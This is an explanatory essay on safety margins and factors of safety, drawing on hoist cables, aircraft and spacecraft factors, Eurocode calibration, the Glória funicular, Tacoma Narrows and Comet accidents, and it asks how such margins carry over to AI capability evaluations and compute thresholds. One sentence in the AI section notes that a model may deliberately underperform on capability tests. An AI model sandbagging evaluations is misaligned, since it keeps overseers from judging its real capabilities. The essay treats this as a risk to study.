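# Uniform Safety Margins and Causal Understanding in AI Risk Management

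## What a safety margin is and what it can cover

A safety margin is the distance that designers or regulators deliberately keep between the conditions they expect and the point where something fails. Builders have added extra strength to their work since antiquity, and engineers began to quantify it explicitly around the mid-nineteenth century. Toxicologists apply the same idea to doses of food additives, and air traffic controllers to the space between aircraft. More recently, regulators and developers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Some rules attach duties to any AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and some developers act on a worrying test result before a model reaches the level they think dangerous. These margins are often the same size for every model, although models could do harm in very different ways.

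The load on a lift cable is the greatest pull it should meet in service, mostly from the weight of the car and its passengers. The cable's capacity is the pull at which it breaks, and its safety factor is capacity divided by load. Under the US rule for personnel hoists, the lifts that carry workers on building sites, the minimum factor rises with speed, from 7.60 at 50 feet per minute to 10.25 at 500, according to the table reproduced by OMB.report. If the load on a hoist running at 500 feet per minute is 2 tonnes, its cables must together hold at least 20.5 tonnes. The gap between capacity and load can also be expressed as a difference, which here is at least 18.5 tonnes.

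Many engineers call the difference a "safety margin" and the ratio a "safety factor", while Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* uses "safety reserve" as the general term. In the broad sense, which suits a comparison across fields, a safety margin is any such deliberate distance, whether a ratio, a difference or a length of time.

The hoist factor is a uniform margin because every hoist of a given speed gets the same one, whatever is most likely to go wrong with it. A hazard-specific margin is one that engineers size for a particular way of failing, using evidence about that way of failing. The hoist regulation also contains something close to a hazard-specific margin. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material hoists, personnel hoists, and elevators* (2022), site operators must take a hoisting rope out of service once it has six randomly distributed broken wires within one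 lay, the length in which a strand winds once around the rope. That limit addresses one failure mechanism, or chain of causes that ends in harm, in which wires snap one after another until the rest cannot carry the car.

### Risk and uncertainty

How far a safety margin can be trusted depends on what its designer does not know. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) applies decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty to engineering. In a decision under risk, the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, as at a roulette table. In a decision under uncertainty, they are unknown or known too imprecisely to use, as in Hansson's example of choosing between two dinner parties. Uncertainty also includes cases where nobody can list the possible outcomes.

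"Risk" has a second technical sense that is easy to confuse with this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the statistically expected amount of harm as the standard meaning in many disciplines. AI policy uses the word in a similar way. For example, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin, et al., 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI standards, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In Hansson's pair of terms, "risk" instead describes a favorable state of knowledge.

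Engineers are rarely in that state. They may know from experience how often a component fails, but they still have to judge whether the figure applies to a new machine in a new place. Some events, such as people's reactions to a new design, have no meaningful probability at all. Hansson mentions drivers who drove faster or braked later once they had better brakes. He argues that when engineers treat a problem as one of known probabilities, they have chosen to simplify it.

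This is the main argument for keeping safety factors even when engineers can calculate a structure's reliability. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps to set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. A safety factor rule is a way of deciding on incomplete data. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, accordingly class such rules as decision methods rather than criteria of rightness. A builder can use a required factor of ten to choose a cable, but the requirement does not show that a cable with a factor of nine is dangerous or that one with a factor of eleven is safe.

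### Five sources of failure

Hansson summarises standard accounts of structural mechanics, in which safety factors compensate for five sources of failure. To sort them, suppose that the real load on a cable is *a* times the expected load, and that its real capacity is *b* times the calculated one. A cable with safety factor *n* then holds as long as *a*/*b* is less than *n*. With a factor of 10.25, the hoist holds even if the load is doubled and the cables have half their supposed strength, because *a*/*b* is then only 4. The factor can therefore absorb errors that act as multipliers on load or capacity, but no value of *n* covers an error that does not enter the calculation.

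| Source of failure | Example on a lift cable | Effect of a larger factor |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loads than foreseen | Workers overfill the car | Plainly helps |
| Worse materials than foreseen | A batch of steel is weaker than its specification | Plainly helps |
| Imperfect theory of the failure mechanism | The formula understates the stress where the cable bends over a pulley | Helps if the formula is wrong by a moderate amount, but not if it leaves out what matters |
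| Unknown failure mechanisms | The wires corrode in a way that nobody has studied | Buys time if the cable weakens slowly; otherwise helps only by luck |
| Human error | A designer misplaces a figure, or a fitter attaches the wrong part | Can absorb the slip in arithmetic, but seldom the wrong part |

Loads and materials vary, and engineers can often describe the variation with a probability distribution, but even then they have little data on the extremes. For example, the gamma and lognormal distributions are both commonly used for the strength of a material. If both have the same average and a standard deviation of 10% of it, both put about 16% of specimens below nine-tenths of the average strength, so engineers could not distinguish them with an ordinary series of tests. Below six-tenths of the average, however, the gamma puts about 1.5 specimens in a million and the lognormal about 0.2.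 These rare weak specimens are the ones that matter for safety, and the estimate of how often they occur depends on the choice of distribution, which a generous safety factor makes less important.

The other three sources are errors in the theory or in its use, and Hansson counts them as genuine uncertainty. He points out that a calculation can hardly include a correction for the possibility that it is wrong. This is a good reason to want some reserve, but a weaker reason to believe that any particular reserve is large enough, because nobody knows the size of the error.

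Not all practising engineers accept the list. In a NASA presentation, *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, Modlin and Zipay (2014) discuss the requirement that aircraft structures withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. They state that this factor covers accidental loads above the expected maximum, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. They exclude modelling errors, poor design, variation in materials, and manufacturing errors such as badly drilled holes, which are instead addressed by competent analysis, statistical standards for materials, and quality assurance. The disagreement arises partly because a factor of 1.5 leaves much less room for mistakes than a factor of ten. But Modlin and Zipay also warn that a high factor cannot make up for inadequate design, ineffective quality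 control or incorrect analysis, which agrees with the algebra.

A large margin of strength in the cable did not prevent the Glória funicular accident in Lisbon. On 3 September 2025 the cable joining the two cabins came away from one of them, and that cabin ran down the hill and crashed, killing sixteen people. Portugal's accident investigation office, GPIAAF (2025), in its *Information Note* on the crash, put the breaking load of the cable at about 68 tonnes. An empty cabin weighed about 14 tonnes, and the slope averaged 18%. Neither cabin was full on that trip, but from those figures even a full one would have pulled on the cable with only roughly 3 tonnes, which makes the ratio of capacity to load more than 20. This estimate ignores friction, jerks and the bending of the cable.

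The cable broke at its attachment to the cabin, where inspectors could not see it without taking the fitting apart. The office's preliminary report, which Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers* quotes, describes wires that had broken gradually. The cable was not certified for carrying passengers and was unsuitable for use with swivels (joints that let its ends turn), which the funicular had. RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports on an external audit that confirmed the mismatch and found no evidence that anyone had tested the cable magnetically after its installation in 2024.

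It is not yet known whether the mismatch caused the break. Identical cables had earlier run for 601 days on the same line without incident, and the investigators are certain that other factors played a part. Their final report should appear by the end of March 2027, according to Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026). Either way, the ratio of 20 applied to sound cable under a steady pull and did not account for the condition of the cable inside the fitting.

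A second, independent layer of protection might have saved the passengers. Hansson lists safety factors as one of four common practices in safe design. Another is a chain of barriers, each independent of the one before, so that the second still works when the first fails for a reason nobody thought of. This is often better protection against unknown mechanisms than a safety factor, because the designer of the second barrier does not need to know why the first one failed. The Glória cabins had pneumatic and manual brakes to protect against the loss of the cable, but GPIAAF found that these could not stop a cabin once the cable no longer balanced its weight, so they were not an independent barrier.

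### Ratios, thresholds and lead times

People use "margin" for at least three arrangements. The hoist cable is an example of only one, a ratio on a measured quantity. Load and capacity are both forces that an engineer can measure or calculate, and the engineer can break sample cables to check.

A threshold is a line that decides who or what falls under a rule. A safety margin is the distance between such a line and the point where danger begins, so a threshold provides a margin only when somebody has estimated that point and deliberately set the line below it. The eight-person limit in a lift car provides one, because the engineer who set it knew roughly what load would break the cable and stayed far below that load. A city's decision to inspect only the lifts that serve more than six floors does not. It may be a sensible use of the inspectors' time, but nobody chose six floors because lifts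 become dangerous at eight or twelve, and a lift that serves five floors is not safer by any known amount.

The best-known threshold in AI law is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Gipiškis and colleagues, the EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk to society at large, and other criteria can lead to the same classification. Regulators can measure compute, and they use it as a proxy for a quantity they cannot measure. Treating the threshold as a safety margin would require an estimate of the amount of compute at which the danger starts.

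A lead time is the interval between a warning and the moment when it is too late to act. It depends on how fast the safety margin shrinks as well as how large it is. A cable with a safety factor of ten that loses 1% of its original strength each month will take 90 months to weaken to the level of its load. A cable with the same safety factor that loses 10% a month will take nine, which leaves its owner much less time to order a new one. Engineers sometimes set the margin in time, by retiring a part well before the end of its estimated life. The operator in Lisbon replaced its cables after 600 days and, according to GPIAAF's note, considered that this limit included a significant safety factor, but the cable failed on day 337.

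### The proposal to carry the margin over to AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a broad range of tasks, including some its developers did not plan. Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help materially with a cyberattack. The result depends on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards to use for which capabilities or risks.

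Gipiškis and colleagues explicitly apply the engineering idea to AI. In one of their risk assessment measures, developers show that their current model keeps a sufficient distance, a "margin of safety", from "a plausible version with dangerous capabilities". The dangerous version might come from the model itself or from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in several steps. Developers would track the distance by measuring how well the model performs on parts of a dangerous task, or on proxy tasks of varying difficulty.

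The catalogue treats "margin of safety" and "safety factor" as synonyms and cites the example of structural engineering, where fasteners on critical structures have safety factors of four or more. Where a factor that large is impractical, it suggests more frequent inspections, additional process controls and cautious assumptions about the worst case. Its entries describe measures but don't prescribe when to use them. It labels some measures experimental, but not safety margins. The same chapter describes several methods of hazard analysis, the structured search for ways in which a system can cause harm.

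Part of the analogy with engineering works. A developer who waits for a model to show a dangerous ability in full has waited too long, just like an engineer who loads a cable until it breaks. But a cable's safety margin is a distance on one scale, since load and capacity are both measured in tonnes, whereas a score on a proxy task and the ability to cause a disaster may not share a scale. Tests of a model are also less dependable than tests of a cable, because they may fail to elicit an ability the model has. A model may even underperform deliberately, which a cable cannot do, and Gipiškis and colleagues list this among their sources of risk.

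They consider a margin particularly relevant to general-purpose models because some of the risks, uses and capabilities may still be unknown at release. But this is the fourth source of failure, the unknown mechanism, for which a larger margin is least dependable. Not knowing the risks is a reason to want a margin, but it also leaves no basis for deciding how large it should be. Hansson made a related point about risk in general in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004): risk always involves something unknown, but an uncertainty is a risk for us only if we know something about it.

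Engineers know enough about overloading a hoist cable for a uniform safety margin against it to mean something. They know that the cable fails through tension, they have broken enough cable to know at what tension, and they know that ten times the expected weight of passengers would not fit in the car. For most of the harms that people fear from AI, at least one of these pieces of knowledge is missing.

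## How engineers size a safety factor

Engineers began to write explicit safety factors into their calculations around the 1850s, and they based the numbers on experience. In 1849 a British Royal Commission asked bridge designers how large the factor should be. Their answers ranged from 3 to 7 and the Commission chose 6, according to a lecture summarised in *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*. Designers then had few formulas for the strength of a girder, and might test one by laying it across two supports and loading it to see whether it broke.

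The lecturer contrasts that factor of 6 with a modern factor of 1.67. The two are not quite comparable, because 1.67 is usually a factor against yielding, the point at which steel starts to stretch permanently. Steel can carry considerably more load before it breaks. But much of the drop is real, because steel is more consistent than the iron of the 1840s and engineers can now calculate stresses that their predecessors had to guess.

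Safety factors did not fall steadily. Zentuti, Booker and colleagues (2018) report in *Probabilistic Structural Integrity* that engineers at first raised them as they learned how much loads and materials vary, because they could not yet quantify the variation. Some called these "factors of ignorance". Galambos, a professor of civil engineering, describes the values as his profession's judgment of what "assures safety most of the time". Engineers still combine precise calculation with judgment. According to *A history of the safety factors* (2011), they compute loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100%.

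### The aircraft factor of 1.5

The factor of 1.5 for aircraft is the best-documented case of how a safety factor became standard. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) traced its history for the US Air Force. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s American designers worked to an "ultimate" load, which the structure had to carry without breaking. They expressed this load in g, as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, and generally assumed that it was about twice the load an aircraft would meet in flight.

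In 1924 the test pilot James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a fighter designed for 8.5 g, which left a safety factor of only 1.09. The Air Corps later raised the design load for fighters to 12 g. In 1930 a pilot reached 9 g in a fighter built to that standard, which left a factor of 1.33.

The 1930 tests also measured the load on the tail, which was about two-thirds of the design load. One team assumed in its report that the factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another assumed 1.5 and took the same measurements as support for the existing design loads. The measurements could not show which factor was right, because each team had assumed its factor before interpreting them.

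The Air Corps made 1.5 a formal requirement in March 1934. Its engineers had noticed that aircraft were flying at up to two-thirds of their ultimate load without apparent harm, and 1.5 is the inverse of two-thirds. Modlin and Zipay state that nobody could substantiate the number statistically at the time. One of the engineers who wrote the Air Corps requirements later called it an opinion about what was representative of service flying. A colleague in civil aviation preferred 1.5 to 2 because a smaller factor lets the pilot use more of a given aircraft's strength. The Air Corps also decided not to design for the highest accelerations on record, because applying the factor to them would have raised the ultimate load to 15.75 g and made the aircraft too heavy.

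Muller and Schmid reject the popular story that the factor of 1.5 came from a 1930s aluminium alloy that broke at about 1.5 times its yield stress. The Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when that alloy came into use, and the previous alloy's ratio was about 1.7.

Engineers have also changed their minds about what the factor is for. When an Air Corps official considered lowering it in 1939, the reply was that it covered fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal. Modlin and Zipay, as noted earlier, exclude errors of analysis. The number stayed the same while its stated purpose changed, which suggests that nobody computed it from the errors it was meant to absorb. Even so, American law requires it for airliners, and decades of safe flying support it.

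That record reflects both the factor and the practices used with it, and a later programme can keep the factor while changing the practices. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen's *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, spacecraft designers took their lower factor of 1.4 from a study for the booster of the X-20, a military spaceplane. The study paired it with a factor of 1.1 against yielding. Later NASA programmes kept the 1.4 and accepted a yield factor of 1.0, but they added other safeguards, such as adjusting the ascent on the day of launch to limit the loads. In the 1990s a working group of NASA engineers set 1.4 by consensus as the minimum for metal structures, in a standard that the agency revalidated as *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022). On aircraft, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves only about 4% of the structure's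 weight.

### One factor, very different risks

As early as the 1920s, some engineers suggested that designers should work from the averages and variances of loads and strengths. Freudenthal (1956) outlined procedures for calculating safety factors from the expected variation of both and from the economics of the structure. Engineers developed most of the theory in the 1960s.

The simplest version treats the load *S* and the resistance *R*, the structural engineer's word for capacity, as independent quantities that each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The structure fails if *R* is less than *S*. The difference *R* − *S* is then also normal. Its mean is the difference of the two means and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure:

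β = (mean *R* − mean *S*) / √(var *R* + var *S*)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point.

Two structures with a mean load of 100 and a mean resistance of 200 both have a safety factor of 2, but their probabilities of failure can differ widely. If the standard deviation is 10 for the load and 20 for the resistance, the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of 100 + 400, or 22.4. The reliability index β is then 100/22.4, or 4.47, and the probability of failure is about 4 in a million. If the standard deviations are 30 and 50, the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of 900 + 2,500, or 58.3. β is then 1.71, and the probability of failure is about 4 in 100, roughly ten thousand times higher.

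How large a factor would make the second structure as safe as the first? If its resistance keeps the same relative scatter of 25%, no factor is enough in this model. However strong the structure, zero resistance lies only four standard deviations below the mean, so β can never exceed 4. That is an artefact of the bell curve, which allows negative strengths. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, give a formula that avoids it, which American engineers used in calibrating their steel code:

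β = ln(mean *R* / mean *S*) / √(*V*<sub>R</sub>² + *V*<sub>S</sub>²)

Here *V* is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. By this formula, the second structure needs a factor of about 5.7 to reach a β of 4.47. But the formula also lowers the first structure's estimated failure probability from 4 in a million to about 0.5 in a million, although the structure is the same. The ranking of the two structures is reliable, but the small probability again depends on the choice of distribution.

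Knowing the scatter can also justify a smaller margin. Zentuti and colleagues describe a forged steel foot pedal that needed a section 33 mm deep under a conventional safety factor of 3, but only 22 mm deep according to a probabilistic analysis.

### Partial factors and calibration

Few engineers run a reliability analysis for an ordinary building. Instead, code writers do the analysis for a whole class of structures and convert the results into factors that designers can apply by hand. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, describe the change from a single global factor, the basis of codes since the late nineteenth century, to the partial factors that arrived in the late 1970s. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, require that

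γ<sub>F</sub> × characteristic load effect ≤ characteristic resistance / γ<sub>M</sub>

The characteristic values are already cautious. For wind, the code uses a pressure with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, and for many materials it uses a strength that only 5% of specimens fall below. The partial factor γ<sub>F</sub> then increases the load, and γ<sub>M</sub> reduces the resistance. γ<sub>F</sub> is the product of a factor for the load and a factor for errors in the model that turns loads into internal forces. γ<sub>M</sub> is the product of a factor for the material and a factor for errors in the resistance formula.

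*Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a simple way to derive such a factor from evidence about the material. For a normally distributed strength with mean μ and coefficient of variation *V*, the characteristic value is μ(1 − 1.64*V*) and the value needed to reach the target reliability index β is μ(1 − αβ*V*), where α reflects how much of the total uncertainty comes from that variable. The partial factor is the first value divided by the second. With a target β of 3.8 and the conventional α of 0.8 for resistance, a material whose strength varies by 10% needs a factor of 1.20, and one that varies by 20% needs 1.71.

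American load and resistance factor design works in much the same way, and can also distinguish between ways of failing. In the rules that Larsen and Raju quote, designers multiply the permanent "dead" load by 1.2 and the "live" load of people and goods by 1.6. They multiply the strength of a steel tension member by 0.90 for yielding and by 0.75 for rupture. If the live load is three times the dead load, the average load factor is 1.5, and the overall factor is 1.67 against yielding and 2.0 against rupture. These margins are hazard-specific, and the margin against rupture is larger because rupture gives less warning.

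For ordinary buildings, the Eurocode sets the target β at 3.8 over 50 years, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. It raises the target to 4.3 where failure would have more serious consequences and lowers it to 3.3 where they would be less serious. Code writers generally base such targets on the average reliability of structures built to earlier codes, on the assumption that society has found it acceptable. Calibration therefore lowers the strength required of structures that have more than they need and raises it for those that have too little, but the overall level still depends on the judgments behind the earlier codes.

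Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, would prefer to choose the target level by minimising expected total cost, including the cost of failures. He notes that code writers have not yet done this strictly. He also warns against reading a target as a physical fact, because a probability of failure is a property of the analysis and all its assumptions, not of the structure.

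Calibration consumes a great deal of data. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, needed the following to test the load factors for common structures:

- the distribution of strength for each material, from steel and concrete to timber, masonry and soil;
- the distributions of self-weight, other permanent loads, wind, snow and the loads that occupants impose;
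- the error of the formulas for nine combinations of material and failure mode (real masonry, for instance, is on average 16% stronger than predicted, with a scatter of 18%);
- the share of each kind of structure in actual construction, as weights for 810 design cases.

The model errors are the hardest to get, because someone has to compare predictions with the loads real members carry. Larsen and Raju mention seven years of research for the American steel building code and, anecdotally, a decade for offshore platforms.

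### Uneven reliability and hidden safety

Even after this work, structures that comply with the same code vary widely in safety. Under one of the three Eurocode formats that Köhler and colleagues studied, the average β was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Those extremes correspond to 50-year failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and about 3 in a million.

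One cause is that the code applies the same factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and imposed loads, although engineers can predict some of these loads much better than others. Köhler and colleagues searched for the separate factors that would bring all the cases as close as possible to the target.

| Load | Current factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
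| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| Imposed | 1.5 | 1.60 |

The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24 with these factors. The authors call the results preliminary and report that European countries have used the different formats for about 20 years without evidence that any of them leads to more failures. This is reassuring about overall safety, but failures from ordinary loads are so rare that 20 years of experience would hardly reveal a moderate difference between the formats.

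Structures may stand up so well partly because of reserves outside the safety factors. Teichgräber and colleagues use the term "hidden safety" for the reserve that comes from models that overestimate loads or underestimate resistance. In the study by Köhler and colleagues, for example, steel's partial factor is 1.00, which adds no margin by itself. But only about 1 steel specimen in 10,000 falls below the characteristic strength, and steel beams in bending carry on average 15% more than the formula predicts.

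Hidden safety can disappear when engineers improve their models. Teichgräber and colleagues examined what happens if designers replace the Eurocode's standard wind model with site measurements and wind tunnel tests. Better information reduces the scatter, which makes structures safer, but it also removes the standard model's conservative bias. In their calculation, losing that bias had the larger effect. The required strength fell to 62% of its former average, and the probability of failure rose by a factor of 4.2.

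Most of the increase came from the terrain and height part of the model, where the standard values were pessimistic. Where the code's estimate had no such bias, better information cut the probability of failure by a fifth. Multiplying the wind load factor by 1.20, from 1.5 to 1.8, restored the original reliability. The required strength was still only 70% of the old average, because designers could put material where it was needed to resist the wind.

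These figures depend on estimates of each model's error, which nobody knows exactly. Still, the study shows why engineers cannot assume that a factor with a good record will work in a new setting. The 1.5 factor for wind worked in combination with a pessimistic model, so an engineer who keeps the factor but improves the model reduces the margin, perhaps without noticing.

### Dangers without probabilities

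All these calculations leave out anything for which nobody has supplied a probability distribution. Doorn and Hansson recommend using safety factors alongside probabilistic analysis to fill this gap. Engineers also apply probabilistic analysis to whole plants, but Doorn and Hansson argue that in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to yield an objective probability of failure. Comparisons between safety measures are more reliable, because many errors affect both measures equally. A designer who relied only on calculated probabilities would have no protection against dangers left out of the calculation, which a safety factor can cover without anyone estimating their probability.

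A defender of probabilistic design can answer that a probability need not be an objective frequency. Vrouwenvelder treats it as a degree of belief, which lets engineers combine judgment with data, revise the result after an inspection, and assign a number to a danger without statistics. This answers the complaint about objectivity, but it does not help with a danger that nobody thought to include, as Vrouwenvelder accepts. He considers wholly unknown phenomena very rare and worries more about hazards that designers forget, neglect or underestimate. For these he points to quality assurance and to robustness, the ability of a structure to suffer local damage without total collapse, rather than to a larger safety factor.

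Whether a safety factor helps against such dangers depends on how they act. Suppose a construction error of unknown probability halves the resistance of the first structure in the earlier example. With a factor of 2, the mean resistance drops to 100, equal to the mean load, and the structure fails half the time. With a factor of 3 and the same relative scatter, the mean resistance drops only to 150, β is 2.77, and the structure fails about 3 times in 1,000. The larger factor makes failure from this error about 180 times less likely, whether the error occurs once in a hundred structures or once in a million. Doorn and Hansson's argument is strongest in cases like this, because the designer gains the protection without knowing the error's probability.

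If the error is instead a missing connection, the member carries nothing, and the structure fails whether the factor is 2, 3 or 10. Köhler's cost analysis leads to the same distinction. He observes that gross human error strongly affects the real probability of failure but not the best choice of strength, provided that extra strength would not make failure from such an error less likely.

Nobody can give a meaningful probability for a crew losing control in cloud, but a reserve of strength can still help because the danger acts through the load on the airframe. Zipay and colleagues describe a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell 30,000 feet in 1985, reached as much as 5 g and survived. Designers of large airliners usually allow for about 2.5 g in manoeuvres, which a factor of 1.5 extends to 3.75 g, so the factor alone does not explain why the aircraft survived. In 1966, turbulence over Japan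 broke up a Boeing 707 with a gust load well beyond the design limit. Extra strength was the right kind of protection against that danger, but the aircraft did not have enough of it.

Doorn and Hansson, quoted in Raizer and Elishakoff's *Historical Notes* (2022), write that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism, and that engineers can use different factors for different mechanisms. Engineers can therefore choose a suitable factor for a mechanism whose probability they do not know, but usually not for a mechanism they have not identified. When the mechanism is unknown, the lack of a probability is a reason to distrust a probabilistic calculation, but it does not justify relying on a safety factor instead.

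Zipay and colleagues describe how some NASA designers came to treat a safety factor of 2.0 as a substitute for testing a structure. Early in the Shuttle programme, engineers accepted that figure for modifications to payloads that had already passed tests to their ultimate load. It then often became the working rule for structures that nobody had tested. NASA's later Constellation programme rejected the practice and required engineers to decide case by case whether analysis was enough and what factor to use. If an analyst has misunderstood how the load travels through a structure, a test can reveal the mistake, but doubling the load in the same analysis repeats it.

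## Accidents in which the margin guarded against the wrong failure

A structure with ample strength against one danger can still lack the right protection against another. Official inquiries into the loss of a bridge, an airliner and a spacecraft recorded what margin each had and how each failed despite it.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge in Washington State with a main span of 2,800 feet. Its designers allowed for winds of 120 mph, according to STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers. They treated wind as a static force, a steady sideways push on the deck. Such a push grows with the square of the wind speed, so a 42 mph wind would exert about an eighth of the force they had allowed for.

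The engineer Clark Eldridge first proposed stiffening the deck with trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep, which cut the cost from $11 million to $6.4 million. He relied on deflection theory, which holds that the weight of a long suspended span resists the sagging that traffic causes, so trusses add little. The finished span was about 3.5 times lighter than the Golden Gate Bridge's and less than half as deep relative to its length.

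The deck moved up and down in the wind even during construction. On the morning of 7 November 1940, in winds of about 40 mph, it rose and fell some 38 times a minute. At around ten o'clock it began to twist instead, more slowly, until the roadway tilted 45 degrees one way and then the other. About an hour later most of the main span fell into the water.

The federal investigators, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), concluded in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, and that oscillation had destroyed it. They added that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints their conclusions.

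Most engineers now describe the twisting as flutter, though they still disagree about what set it off. The air flowing past a twisting deck exerts a force that depends on the deck's own motion. Above a certain wind speed this force feeds more energy into the twisting than friction in the structure removes. In a simplified model,

net damping = *c* − *bU*

where *c* is the damping of the structure, *U* is the wind speed and *b* depends on the shape of the deck. Below the critical speed *c*/*b*, any twist dies away. Above it, the net damping is negative and each twist is larger than the last. The strength of the steel does not appear in the expression and only determines how long the deck lasts. If the twist doubles every minute, a deck that can survive twice as much twisting lasts one minute longer.

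Wind had caused suspension bridges to fail before. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* cites an article that J. K. Finch of Columbia University published four months after the collapse. Finch reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures and concluded that engineers had forgotten the early ones caused by wind. The federal investigators also knew of these cases, but wrote that nobody had realised the same forces could endanger such a large bridge.

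The replacement bridge has open trusses 33 feet deep, and the US government now requires wind tunnel tests for bridges built with federal money. These tests let designers estimate the critical wind speed and keep it well above any wind they expect, a separate margin from the one on static force.

### The Comet, 1954

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service. It cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and its cabin pressure exceeded the outside pressure by 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) uses *P* for this working difference. British rules required a design pressure of 2*P* and allowed the material to reach its ultimate strength at that pressure. De Havilland designed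 for 2.5*P* and tested two sections of the cabin to 2*P*.

The company had two reasons. It wanted a larger margin against the failure of windows, doors and hatches, which experience had shown to be a serious risk. It also believed, as the British regulator and other experts did, that a cabin that survived 2*P* undamaged would not fail from metal fatigue in service. Fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, even loads much too small to break it at once. Nobody had calculated how large the static margin needed to be to prevent fatigue failure.

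By 1953 experts had begun to doubt that static strength was enough, so de Havilland pressurised the front test section repeatedly. It withstood about 18,000 cycles before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 pressurised flights in its life, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. A committee of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator reviewed the possible causes, judged fire the most likely and called for many modifications. It looked for fatigue mainly in the wings, and de Havilland's designers still thought that the 18,000 cycles removed any doubt about the cabin. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, none of the modifications addressed fatigue in the fuselage.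 Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, with 900 pressurised flights, crashed near Naples and killed 21 people.

Government researchers then put a complete Comet cabin into a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. The aircraft had made 1,230 real flights, and after the equivalent of another 1,830 the cabin burst, starting at a window corner. It had lasted 3,060 real and simulated flights, about a sixth of the life that de Havilland had measured. The court concluded that fatigue had caused the Elba accident. It could reach no definite conclusion about the Naples accident because nobody could recover the wreckage, as the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

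De Havilland's static tests help explain why its specimen lasted so much longer. Before the fatigue test, the company had pressurized the front section to 2*P* twice and to between *P* and 2*P* many more times. The complete aircraft had never been pressurized above about 1.33*P*.

The researchers estimated the stress at the edge of a window corner as 43,000 pounds per square inch at the working pressure, *P*. In a test at 2*P*, the metal at the corner stretched permanently and the skin around it took up some of the load. If the metal had stayed elastic, the stress would have reached 86,000, well above the 65,000 or so at which the alloy breaks. When the testers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. If the corner yielded at 55,000, for example, the stress there then fell by 86,000, to a compression of 31,000. Each later application of *P*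 added 43,000, which brought the corner to a tension of only 12,000 instead of 43,000. Fatigue cracks start and grow more slowly at a lower tension.

The test that proved the static margin had therefore made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew of this possibility, but thought that 18,000 cycles were enough to allow for it. The court considered his view to have been reasonable at the time and called the effect at least a partial explanation. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have altered the stresses around them.

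A single test would have been weak evidence in any case. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives a range of at least nine to one for the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures under high stress. If de Havilland's specimen had been at the top of such a range, the shortest-lived aircraft would have failed after about 2,000 flights. Walter Tye, the regulator's chief technical officer, was not entirely satisfied that fatigue was the cause, because he thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at about a third of the life of the one in the tank. But the three lives, 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights, differ by a factor of only about 3.4, well within that range.

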